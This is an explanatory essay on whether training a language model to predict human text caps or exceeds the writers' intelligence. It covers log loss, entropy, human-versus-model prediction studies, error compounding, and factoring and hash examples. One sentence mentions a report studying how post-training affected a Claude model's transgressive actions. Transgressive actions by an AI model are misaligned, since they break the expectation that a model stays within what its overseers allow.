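# What "intelligence" and "prediction" mean in the argument that a predictor of human text must be as smart as its writers

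## The argument and the claims it runs together

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies build their chatbots and coding agents around these programs, which learn much of what they use from text that people wrote. People disagree about whether learning from human text limits the programs. One side holds that a program that learns by predicting human writing can at best equal the writers. The other side answers that predicting human writing well enough takes at least as much intelligence as the writers had. Both positions depend on the words "prediction" and "intelligence", which people use in several senses, and both sides tend to mix up four separate claims.

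### How developers make a language model

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, it computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is to come next. *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an example. A doctor is writing a report on a patient who became confused and began to shake on the third day in hospital, and the next word will describe the patient's blood ammonia level. The model might give "elevated" a probability of 70% and "normal" 20%, and divide the other 10% among other words. The next word in the report is actually "normal", so the training procedure adjusts each of the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, very slightly in the direction that would have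 made "normal" more probable.

Pretraining repeats this step over an enormous body of text. Nobody has to mark the answers, because the text contains the right one at each position. Pretraining reduces log loss, a penalty that shrinks as the model gives more probability to the token that comes next in the text.

Post-training then changes the model by other means. *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026) describes one common method, in which human evaluators give feedback on the model's answers, sometimes only a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Developers can use a batch of these judgements to train a reward function, a second program that scores the remaining answers automatically. Where a computer can check an answer, as it can with a formal proof, they can also reward the model for being correct. This is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different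 answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

A model outputs a table of probabilities for the next token. To generate text, software repeatedly draws a token from the table, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This is called sampling, and it has a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the draws follow the probabilities, so "elevated" would be drawn seven times in ten in the hospital example. Near 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so it would pick "elevated" every time.

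The predictor is the system that assigns the probabilities. The producer is whatever generated the text, and it often includes more than a writer. For example, the word "normal" appears in a blood test report because a doctor typed it, but also because of what was in the patient's blood.

### The case for a ceiling

The ceiling claim is that a model trained to predict human text cannot become more intelligent than the people who wrote it, because it only copies them. The blog post *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* sets out the reasoning before rejecting it ("GPT-N" stands for a future model in OpenAI's GPT series). Humans wrote the text, so a model could predict all of it by modelling humans. Nobody yet knows the genome of the next pandemic virus or how to prove certain very hard theorems, so the genome and the proofs appear in no text and the model never has to predict them. Training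 rewards only what helps prediction, so on this account it never rewards superhuman abilities.

The puzzle also arises in imitation learning, where a program learns a task from records of an expert doing it. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) lists as a common point of confusion how a program trained only to mimic an expert could match or outperform that expert.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, state the claim more carefully. David Silver helped lead the development of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning. They write that imitating humans "in isolation has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important topics. The words "in isolation" leave room for a model that imitates first and learns some other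 way later. As an illustration, they say that an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, one from 1,000 years ago by God or gods, and one from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People got from each stage to the next by testing ideas against the world.

That is a fair point about what a model would conclude if it reasoned as its writers did, but it is weaker as a point about what prediction rewards. If Anyone Builds It's *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* gives its own historical case, in which an AI knows only texts from before 1601 and has to predict the positions of Mars that the astronomer Tycho Brahe noted each evening. The better it worked out how planets move, the better it would score, although Brahe himself never found the law they follow.

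Two other arguments sound like the ceiling claim but are about something else. In the first, Silver and Sutton argue that if people decide which answers earn a reward, the model cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. Kahn gives the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee, which the expert commentators took for a blunder but which proved key to the win. A human rater might well have marked it down. This limit comes from a kind of post-training, not from predicting text.

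The other argument concerns how little information text contains. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, made it in an interview reported at the end of November 2026 in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A typical large model trains on about 20 trillion tokens of roughly three bytes each, and LeCun puts the publicly available text of the internet at about 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about two megabytes a second through the optic nerve, which gives a similar total from vision alone. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce even human-level AI. His comparison uses raw bytes, and one moment of vision largely repeats the last, so it is only a rough guide to how much a child learns. The argument is about information missing from text, so its validity does not depend on describing language models as copyists.

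### The reply of 2023

In March 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, about the ceiling claim, that next-token prediction can at best match human performance. Sutskever disputed it, though he granted that a system that learns to predict what people do would seem able only to copy them. He argued that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led someone to write it. He added that a model that understood people well enough might also work out what an imaginary person, wiser than any real one, would do.

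The fullest statement of the reply followed on 8 April 2023, in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023). Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of everything on the internet, and to consider whether this would require no more intelligence than the smartest person who ever wrote there had. Yudkowsky argued that it would require more. Some text records things its writers did not have to predict, such as the results section of a scientific paper or a news story about that day's events. Other text is easy to write but very hard to predict, such as a large number followed by its two prime factors, or a scrambled code called a hash followed by the text it came from. Yudkowsky also argued that an actor who can foresee which errors a person will make need not be prone to them.

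Yudkowsky was answering a view that people actually held. A reader of the post reported talking with skilled Google engineers who thought that neural networks, however large, had to level off at human intelligence because the internet is at that level. The reader said they changed their minds when they heard the hash example. The housewarming guest in *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* also conceded within minutes, after a similar reply that the process behind the text includes everything the writers were dealing with, and that "humans are just the bits of the universe that touch the keyboard".

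### Four claims

The exchange contains at least these four claims:

- The ceiling claim: a model trained to predict human text cannot become more intelligent than the people who wrote it.
- The no-ceiling claim: the training objective goes on rewarding ability beyond that of the writers.
- The necessity claim: predicting a producer's text well requires at least the producer's intelligence.
- The attainment claim: models actually trained on human text do reach or pass their writers' intelligence.

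The ceiling claim is about what a model can become, while the no-ceiling claim is about what training rewards, so the two are not quite opposites. A prize for a two-minute mile rewards running faster than anyone can run, but it does not produce two-minute milers. If the no-ceiling claim is true, it defeats the argument from copying, but something else might still limit a model, such as too little information in the text, as LeCun thinks, or the wrong network design. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* makes this distinction explicit. It argues only that the fact that humans wrote the internet is no reason to think a language model can't learn superhuman chess, not that one will learn it.

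The necessity claim covers every possible predictor, including ones nobody will ever build, while the attainment claim covers machines that exist, and only evidence about those machines can settle it. Either claim could be true without the other. A model that learned a good deal from each of a thousand specialists might be more capable overall than any one of them, as a commenter on the same blog post pointed out, and still be poor at predicting what a given specialist would write next.

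The hospital report shows how easily a listener can confuse one claim with another. Suppose a doctor says that a model trained on such reports can never know more medicine than the doctors who wrote them. A colleague answers that the writer only copied down the ammonia result, whereas the model has to guess it beforehand, so training would keep rewarding medical knowledge even after the model knew more than the writer. This is a good defence of the no-ceiling claim. But a listener may conclude that anything which predicts these reports well must know as much medicine as a doctor. This is the necessity claim, and it does not follow. If nine in ten such patients have raised ammonia, a program that has only counted past cases will pick the right word nine times in ten. Another listener may conclude that today's models diagnose better than doctors. This is the attainment claim, and the colleague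 has offered no evidence about any actual model.

Published versions of the argument also make it easy to move from one of these claims to another. *If Anyone Builds It* goes directly from the ammonia story to a model that, after enough training, performs certain diagnoses better than most doctors, though the same page leaves open whether language models will get as far as automating science. In his post, Yudkowsky first denies that a predictor need only be as intelligent as the producer, which is the no-ceiling claim. He then adds that predicting a particular thing generally takes more intelligence than generating a realistic one, which is close to the necessity claim. He does not assert attainment, since he concedes that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, was still less smart than a human in many ways. Paul Christiano and Jan Kulveit, two alignment researchers who criticised the post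 in its comments, both accepted that the task has no human-level cap but disputed what Yudkowsky concluded from that.

### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the argument that prediction leads to intelligence at or above the human level looks like this:

1. Developers train the model to predict text that people wrote.
2. Predicting that text well takes certain abilities.
3. Those abilities are intelligence.
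4. Training delivers them.

If all four claims hold, and the abilities in question are at least those of the writers, a model trained on human text will be at least as intelligent as the people who wrote it.

Premise 1 depends on what "predict" means. In the narrow sense of assigning probabilities to tokens, the premise just describes pretraining. Sutton uses the word more strictly. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, he says that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

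Premise 2 depends on what it means to predict "well". The program that counts past cases predicts ammonia results well by one standard. Yudkowsky's examples of prime numbers and hashes set a much higher standard, which no existing model comes near meeting. The abilities a predictor needs under premise 2 depend on the standard, and people who defend the premise seldom say which standard they mean.

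Premise 3 depends on what "intelligence" means. It is easy to grant if intelligence means skill at a wide range of tasks, but not if intelligence requires the ability to achieve goals, as Sutton holds.

The no-ceiling claim does not support the word "delivers" in premise 4, because it establishes at most that training rewards an ability. Whether the finished model has that ability depends on the size and design of the network, the data and the amount of computation. If Anyone Builds It treats this as a separate question, and its answer, drafted in early 2025, was that language models were not quite there yet.

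The no-ceiling claim requires only premise 1 and a weak version of premise 2, that predicting some of the text requires abilities its writers lacked. The necessity claim requires strong versions of premises 2 and 3 that hold for any predictor and any producer. The attainment claim requires all four premises, unless someone establishes it directly by testing models.

The impressive results of the leading models in 2026 don't directly test the argument, because these models are not pure predictors of human text. A note added to *If Anyone Builds It* after its first draft records that AI systems had begun to do novel mathematics and to outperform human mathematicians in some ways. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, describes Claude Fable 5.1 as improved at novel mathematical and scientific reasoning. But training now involves more than predicting text. Anthropic's April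 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview examines the model's internal workings on transcripts from reinforcement learning and how post-training affected its transgressive actions. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever repeated a claim from Twitter that companies now use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. This is hearsay, though it fits the general direction. The training text is also no longer all human. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists synthetic data, which computers generate, alongside text from the internet and other datasets.

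AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, learned from a mixture of human proofs and a far larger number of its own. Silver and Sutton report that it started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error against a proof checker. Its success does not refute their version of the ceiling claim, which was about imitation alone, or confirm the attainment claim for prediction, because the result does not show how much the human proofs contributed. To test the attainment claim, researchers need models trained only to predict human data.

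## What a text predictor is scored on

Whether predicting human text takes intelligence depends on how well the model has to predict. Pretraining uses an exact measure of prediction quality called log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits. A token given a probability of 1 has a loss of 0 bits, a probability of one half gives 1 bit, one quarter gives 2 bits, and each further halving adds another bit.

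In the hospital example from If Anyone Builds It, the model gave a 20% probability to "normal", the word that came next, so its loss was −log₂ 0.2, or 2.32 bits. If the next word had been "elevated", which the model gave 70%, the loss would have been 0.51 bits. If all other words are treated as a single outcome with a probability of 10%, to keep the arithmetic simple, the loss for that outcome would have been 3.32 bits.

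### The entropy floor

A loss of 2.32 bits on one word doesn't show that the model predicted badly, because the less likely word sometimes comes. To judge the model, one has to average over many reports. Suppose that, of all the reports that read exactly like this one up to the missing word, 60% continue with "elevated", 30% with "normal" and 10% with something else. The model's average loss over them is

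0.6 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 2.322 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 1.338 bits.

A predictor that gave the three outcomes exactly 60%, 30% and 10% would average

0.6 × 0.737 + 0.3 × 1.737 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 1.295 bits.

No other set of probabilities does better, so 1.295 bits is the entropy floor. The model's error is the difference between its score and that floor, 0.042 bits before rounding.

The same split works for any predictor. Write p for the true frequencies and q for the model's probabilities. Then

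H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The left side is the cross-entropy, −Σ p log₂ q, which is the model's average loss. The entropy H(p), or −Σ p log₂ p, is the lowest average loss any model can achieve. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖q), or Σ p log₂(p/q), measures the loss from the model's own error. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves the identity for whole documents.

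This identity is probably the clearest support for the no-ceiling claim, because the writer's ability appears nowhere in it. The model can keep lowering its loss until its probabilities match the true frequencies and the loss reaches its floor, whether or not any doctor could have stated those frequencies.

The floor depends on what information the predictor has. If the report had mentioned earlier that the patient had severe liver disease, the true probabilities might be 90%, 8% and 2%, and the floor would drop to 0.54 bits. The floor is zero for the doctor, who has the laboratory result.

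Nobody knows the true frequencies behind internet text, so developers can measure only the sum of the floor and the error. They can still compare two models on the same text, because subtracting one loss from the other cancels the floor. But a gap in knowledge can make little difference to the total loss. In the hospital example, the model overrates the chance of a raised result by ten percentage points, and correcting that would reduce its loss by only about 3%.

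Researchers often report perplexity instead of average loss. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average loss in bits. For the hospital model it is about 2.5, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among 2.5 equally likely words.

### Why the loss is a logarithm

A simpler score would be the probability given to the right word, with higher being better. Under that score, a predictor that gave the true frequencies of 60%, 30% and 10% would average 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, while one that put 100% on "elevated" every time would average 0.60. Training would therefore produce a model that always puts 100% on one word. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from If Anyone Builds It, explains this with a similar example. Under log loss, a predictor that put 100% on "elevated" would receive an infinite loss the first time the word was "normal". The predictor that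 gives the true frequencies has the lowest average log loss.

Some other scoring rules also reward honest probabilities, but according to If Anyone Builds It, only the logarithm also gives the same total however a question is divided up. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% probability that the sky is blue, and a 90% probability that the ground is dry if the sky is blue. If both turn out to be true, the penalties are 0.32 and 0.15 bits, which add up to 0.47. Scoring them as a single outcome with a probability of 72% also gives a penalty of 0.47 bits.

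For text, this means the losses on a document's tokens add up to the loss on the whole document. The model that gives real documents the highest probability therefore also has the lowest total loss on their tokens. So the score isn't short-sighted in that respect, although people sometimes object that next-token prediction is because it looks only one token ahead.

The total loss is also very nearly the length of the file produced by compressing the text with arithmetic coding. Sender and receiver run the same model and start with the line from 0 to 1. They give "elevated" the stretch from 0 to 0.7, "normal" the stretch from 0.7 to 0.9, and everything else the remainder. If the word is "normal", they keep the stretch from 0.7 to 0.9 and divide it the same way for the next token. The final stretch is as wide as the probability the model gave the whole text. The sender transmits a binary number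 that picks out this stretch, and the receiver uses the model to recover the words. A text with a higher probability gets a wider stretch, which takes fewer digits to pick out. The code is at most 2 bits longer than the total log loss.

Conversely, a compressor that reduces a text to L bits can be treated as giving that text a probability of at least 2 to the power of −L. In *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) prove that this yields an efficient next-token predictor if the compressed texts sort in the same alphabetical order as the originals, as they do with arithmetic coding. The predictor's excess loss is then no larger than the compressor's excess length. Without this ordering, the equivalence fails if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptographers believe there are. For some sources of text, a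 compressor can then reach the entropy floor exactly, while every efficient predictor has an excess loss that grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. So "prediction is compression" holds for arithmetic coding but not for every compressor. Mazor and colleagues think this helps to explain why language models make excellent compressors while predictors built from ordinary compressors have been poor.

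### Three things people call predicting a text

Log loss scores the probabilities that a model gives to every possible next token. In everyday speech, predicting the next word means naming it, and people also call it prediction when a model writes its own paragraph. A system can do well at one of these three tasks and badly at another.

The table compares three predictors on the hospital report, with true frequencies of 60%, 30% and 10%.

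| Probabilities for "elevated", "normal" and anything else | Right when it names the likeliest word | Right when it draws a word from its probabilities | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 60% | 46% | 1.295 bits |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 60% | 49% | 1.338 bits |
| 99%, 0.5%, 0.5% | 60% | 60% | 3.066 bits |

All three predictors rank "elevated" as the most likely word, so their top choices are right equally often, but their log losses are very different. The overconfident predictor does worse than one that knows nothing and gives each outcome a probability of one third, for a log loss of 1.585 bits. Yet when the predictors sample words from their own probabilities, the overconfident one matches the real report most often and the perfect one least often.

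Writing a plausible report is a different skill again. A program could do it without any information about how often the result is normal. If it put "elevated" in every report, each sentence would be believable, and a reader would have to see many reports to notice that the result was never normal.

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated the entropy of English in 1951 with a guessing game that nearly conflates two of these. A person saw part of a text and guessed the next letter until they got it right. Shannon recorded the number of guesses and used it to calculate bounds on the entropy. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) objects to treating the game as language modelling, because the player tries to name the real letter and never estimates its probability. A player may rank the letters correctly from most to least likely without knowing whether the most likely one has a 40%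 or a 90% chance.

### People against language models

For several years, a figure circulated that put human perplexity at about 12, against 20.5 for OpenAI's GPT-3. If it was right, people were still much better than the best models at the task the models were trained on. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) traced the human figure to a study whose participants rated how human various sentences sounded and never predicted a word. Its researchers fitted a curve to the scores of some weak models, then extended it far beyond them to estimate the perplexity that would match a "human" rating.

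Shlegeris and colleagues used two games to measure how well people predict text. In the first, 60 people read passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and guessed the most likely next token. After each guess they saw the right answer and moved on to the next one. They made 18,530 guesses in all and were right about 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data. Even GPT-Neo-125M, with only 125 million parameters, scored higher than every player. Practice didn't seem to help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%.

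The models had one clear advantage over the players because they had learned from text split into tokens. When the researchers kept only the tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. But this filter also removed many rare names, which a model may know and a person may not, so the researchers could not tell how much of the change came from removing the awkward tokens.

The first game tests whether people can name the most likely token, which isn't what pretraining rewards, so the researchers built a second game to estimate human perplexity. Since nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, 54 people each saw a passage and two candidates for the next token, one real and one from GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 117 million parameters. They rated how likely a given candidate was to be the real one, choosing from 11 probabilities between 1% and 99%. The researchers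 could use many such pairs to estimate how much probability people in effect gave to the real token. A player might also try to spot which token looked machine-made, so the researchers weighted the points to make judging only how well each token fitted the passage the best strategy.

People again did worse than GPT-2 small, but this result is less secure than the one from the guessing game. It rests on only 120 passages, and some players found the scoring hard to follow. The method is also very sensitive to badly judged probabilities, and a person who understands a passage may be poor at saying whether one word is four times or forty times as likely as another. The calculation assumes that everyone has the same probabilities in mind. However, the method tends to underestimate the perplexity of anyone whose guesses differ a lot from GPT-2's, which would make the human players look better than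 they were. The researchers concluded that they had reasonable evidence that human perplexity is high, but no precise figure for it.

In an independent experiment, GPT-2 was also better than people at naming the next word. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, had 50 people predict each of the 5,113 words of a podcast transcript from the ten words before it. Shlegeris and colleagues report that people were right 28% of the time and GPT-2 36%.

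Researchers have since moved from testing whether models predict text better than people to studying why. In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (2023), people and GPT-2 small were about equally accurate on the first reading of a passage, and they found the same words easy or hard (a correlation of 0.87). When the passage was repeated, the accuracy of the model, which could look back at every earlier word, rose sharply. The accuracy of the people, who had to rely on memory, did not. By the third reading the correlation had fallen to 0.05.

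Oh and Linzen (2025) add long-term memory to this explanation in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*. A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion. A model has very likely memorized that "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" is followed by "Tupelo", a fact many readers never knew. Psychologists had been using language models to estimate how predictable readers find each word. Until about 2022, models with a lower loss matched people's reading times better. After that the relation reversed, because newer models easily predicted words that readers found harder.

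Low loss on text is therefore different from matching what readers expect. *Predict the Next Word* (Ilia, 2024) compared the models GPT-2, BLOOM and ChatGPT with the range of next words that a group of English speakers suggested, and all three matched that range poorly.

*Information Theory of Meaningful Communication* (2024) reports a small comparison on longer stretches of text. Thirteen people read stories and tried to predict the next clause. In one attempt, ChatGPT correctly predicted eight clauses that none of the six or seven people who saw them had predicted. The paper notes that ChatGPT may have remembered the stories from its training.

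The 2022 models are long out of date, but their weakness makes them useful for the argument about intelligence. GPT-Neo-125M and GPT-2 small wrote less coherent text than people and were far worse at most tasks, yet they got better prediction scores. So a program can beat people at predicting text on average without having anything like their intelligence. This refutes the loosest form of the necessity claim, in which "predicting well" means predicting better than a person could. It leaves open a stricter form, in which the predictor has to come close to the entropy floor.

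Shlegeris and colleagues argue that the mismatch arises because writing coherently takes only one reasonable continuation, while predicting well requires judging how likely each one is. That includes judging the likelihood of spellings, names and turns of phrase that don't affect whether the text makes sense.

A text predictor's score is an average over all tokens. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites measurements in which only about 9% of tokens depended strongly on distant context. A model's perplexity on those tokens had a correlation of about −0.96 with its performance on practical tasks, while its perplexity on the other 91% had almost no relation to that performance. So a model can improve its score a great deal on the more common tokens while learning little that anyone would call intelligence.

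### Predicting real text and continuing one's own

During pretraining, the model always predicts the next word from real text. If it gives "normal" a probability of only 20% and the next word in the report is "normal", it is penalized for the low probability and then predicts the following word with "normal" in front of it. Researchers call this teacher forcing. When the model generates a report, each word it draws becomes part of the text it predicts from, including any mistakes. If it draws "elevated", it has to continue a report about a patient whose ammonia is raised.

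LeCun bases a well-known objection on this. In a March 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he argues that each token the model produces has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable ones. If that chance is e, and errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, the formula on his slide in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. With an error rate of 1%, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 200-token answer has a 13% chance.

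The algebra is correct, but Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, doubts that real systems meet its two assumptions: that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from them. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption". A reply in the discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* disputes the second. A model that writes out its working can correct an earlier wrong answer, so the chance of a wrong final answer can fall as the text gets longer.

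Another commenter defended a version of the objection that doesn't assume that errors are independent. If the model's probabilities differ even slightly from the true ones at every step, a long text drawn from the model will be far less probable under the true probabilities than a typical human text. The model therefore ends up having to continue text unlike anything it trained on. The reply was that the model only needs to keep making sense, not reproduce a probable human document word for word. That seems right to me as a point about the mathematics, but only measurement can settle how far real models drift.

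In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how errors build up over many turns of a deliberately easy task. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Almost every model was near-perfect on the first turn. Within 15 turns, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, was less than 50% likely to have made no mistakes. Accuracy on individual turns also fell, which would not happen if the error rate were constant. To find out why, the researchers planted wrong totals in the earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100. Errors were therefore not independent, and the models did worse on this task than LeCun's formula implies.

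Earlier mistakes did not affect the accuracy of models that reason in writing before they answer, and OpenAI's GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues also point out that the formula gives grounds for optimism, because small gains in accuracy per step let a model complete much longer tasks. At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without error, and at 99.9% about 690.

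Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning the task at all. The error formula leaves this problem out because it assumes that the model has learned to predict real text accurately and makes mistakes only when it generates. A program that checks the output and backtracks might correct those mistakes, but a failure to learn the task is a deeper problem.

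Their example is a map in which several separate paths lead out from a starting point, and the model has to write down the path that ends at a given goal. Only the first step is hard, because choosing the right path requires looking ahead to the goal. During training, however, the model is given the correct earlier steps, so it can get every later step right by looking up which point comes next on the map. It learns this shortcut but doesn't learn to choose the right path. Two quite different kinds of network failed this way on new maps of the same type, though training them to predict several tokens at once helped in some settings. Average loss can hide such a failure. With two paths of five steps each, a model that guesses the first step and looks up the rest has a total loss of 1 bit over five tokens, or 0.2 bits per token, but takes the wrong path half the time.

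In theory, errors need not grow with length under certain conditions. Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, suggest that the growth seen in practice may come from the network's design, the data or the training process rather than from a basic limit of next-token prediction. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, set out the underlying result. If some setting of the network's parameters reproduces the true probabilities exactly, training on log loss with enough data gives a model whose texts are nearly as good as real ones, however long they are. If no setting does, the error can grow with length, even when some setting would produce good texts. No training objective that adds up a loss for each token avoids this entirely. No network is likely to match the whole internet exactly, so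 LeCun's worry still partly applies.

Cao and Vempala instead ask whether any test could tell the model's continuations from real ones. The test reads a real text up to some point, then reads the next k tokens, which come either from the same document or from the model, and outputs 1 or 0. It might check the grammar or whether a calculation is correct. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 for the model's tokens and how often it does so for the real ones, averaged over all positions.

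If the model's own error were extremely small, no test could have much of an advantage. An error of about 0.0003 bits per token limits the advantage on 100 tokens to about 0.1. The main theorem is more useful because it doesn't require the error to be that small. Its proof goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose a test has advantage α. One can then improve the model by making the continuations that the test flags less probable, which lowers the average loss by at least α²/4k.
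2. A moderately larger network can carry out this correction. So if training a moderately larger network to its lowest possible loss brings less improvement than that, no test of the permitted size has advantage α against the smaller network.
3. The loss starts at a finite value and can't fall below zero, so it can drop by such an amount only a limited number of times. If one picks a network size at random from a large enough range, the next size up will probably bring too little improvement.

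Trying two network sizes is enough, with a probability of at least 90%, to find a model that no permitted test can distinguish from the training text by more than a chosen margin. This doesn't require knowing what the tests are. The network's size grows only polynomially with k and the size of the tests, and doesn't depend on the document's length.

The theorem is a good answer to the idea that training on single tokens can't produce coherent longer passages. It doesn't support the idea that the passages will be better than human ones, because it compares them with the training text. If a certain share of the calculations in that text are wrong, a model that passes every test will get about the same share wrong.

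The assumptions also differ greatly from practice. The theorem covers recurrent neural networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a fixed-size memory forward, whereas most current language models are transformers. It assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for a network of the given size, and doesn't establish how much data this would take. The k tokens always follow real text, so the theorem doesn't directly cover a model that is continuing from thousands of tokens of its own output. The network's running time may also have to grow exponentially with k, and Cao and Vempala think this is unavoidable for some texts, such as a large number followed by its prime factors.

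## When predicting a text is harder than writing it

The first example in Yudkowsky's 2023 post is a large number followed by its prime factors, which Cao and Vempala also single out as text requiring a lot of computation to predict. It is the strongest support for the no-ceiling claim, because anyone with a computer can write such a line, but nobody has published an efficient way to predict it.

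### A product and its factors

In the line "10403 = 101 × 103", the writer picks two primes, multiplies them and puts the product first. A model that predicts text from left to right is given "10403 =" and has to assign a probability to each possible first factor. A model that can't factor might spread its probability evenly over the 143 three-digit primes, for a loss of about 7.2 bits. If the smaller prime always comes first, only one answer fits, so a model that can factor has zero loss. The entropy floor is therefore zero, and all 7.2 bits come from the other model's inability to factor.

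Factoring 10403 is not hard. Dividing by each prime in turn takes at most 26 attempts. A shortcut is to notice that 10403 is 102² − 1, which equals (102 − 1) × (102 + 1). Once the model has the first factor, a single division gives the second, so nearly all the difficulty is in predicting the first.

A large example is *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026), a page that shows a 270-digit number, then its two 135-digit prime factors. Multiplying the primes by the method taught in school takes about 18,000 single-digit multiplications, which a computer does in well under a second. Finding the primes from their product by trial division would mean trying about 2 × 10¹³² primes. Much better methods exist, and Weis found the factors with Anthropic's Claude on 19 September 2026. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that the work used idle graphics chips and that ordinary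 computers could not yet factor RSA-2048, a similar number with 617 digits.

A future model that trains on Weis's page will have to predict the primes from their product. Now that the primes are public, it could memorize them instead of factoring the product, so training rewards the ability to factor only when a line contains new primes.

### A hash and the text behind it

Yudkowsky's second example uses a hash function, a procedure that turns a text of any length into a short string that looks random. The same text always gives the same string. For a good hash function, nobody knows a better way to recover the text from the string than to guess texts and hash each one. The writer chooses a text, computes its hash, and writes the hash followed by the text. If the text is 20 random lower-case letters, there are about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities, and a model that can't reverse the hash has a loss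 of 94 bits when predicting the letters.

A hash doesn't protect a text that someone can guess. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how, in November 2026, Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of the title of an Anthropic paper on cryptography so that he could later prove he had known about the paper early. Michael DeBono then used two AI models, Gemini and Fable, to recover the title, essentially by guessing every plausible one. When the hashed text is ordinary, a predictor can therefore do well on a hash line without breaking the hash function, if it knows what people are likely to write and has enough computation to test its guesses.

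Yudkowsky used hashes to contrast prediction with the training of a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces samples and a second tries to tell them from real ones. To fool the second network, the first only has to choose a text and hash it, as the human writer did. The predictor has to continue from a hash that somebody else chose. Christiano replied that if the first network also has to complete a given text convincingly, its task is even harder than the predictor's. So the hash line is hard because someone else began it, and the contrast with adversarial networks holds only when the network can write the whole line itself.

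### One-way functions and the formal result

Multiplying two large primes and hashing a text are both candidate one-way functions. A function f is one-way if a fast algorithm can compute f(x) from x, but any fast algorithm given f(x) for a random x has only a vanishingly small chance of finding an input with that output. "Fast" here means polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P is different from NP, a famous open problem in mathematics.

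In an appendix, Cao and Vempala turn the example of the primes into a theorem. They consider texts of length n that read "The prime factors of m are p₁ × p₂", where p₁ and p₂ are random primes of n/4 digits and m is their product. They assume that factoring is hard on average. Precisely, for every polynomial-time algorithm there is a size beyond which it factors the product of two random primes at most 1% of the time. The argument then has three steps:

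1. A program can write these texts in polynomial time. It draws random numbers and tests them until it has two primes, multiplies them, and prints the product followed by the primes.
2. Suppose a polynomial-time language model could generate the same texts one token at a time, with nearly the right probabilities. Given the words "The prime factors of m are", it would often continue with the correct primes.
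3. Anyone could then factor m by giving the model that prompt, which contradicts the assumption.

For long enough texts, the statistical distance between the model's output and the real texts is at least 0.99. This distance is 0 when both sources produce every text with the same probability, and 1 when they never produce the same text.

A simple program can write the line that a language model can't, because the program keeps the primes in memory while it prints the product. The language model has only the text so far to work from, even when it wrote that text itself. After it generates the digits of m, it has no record of any primes behind them and has to factor m to find them.

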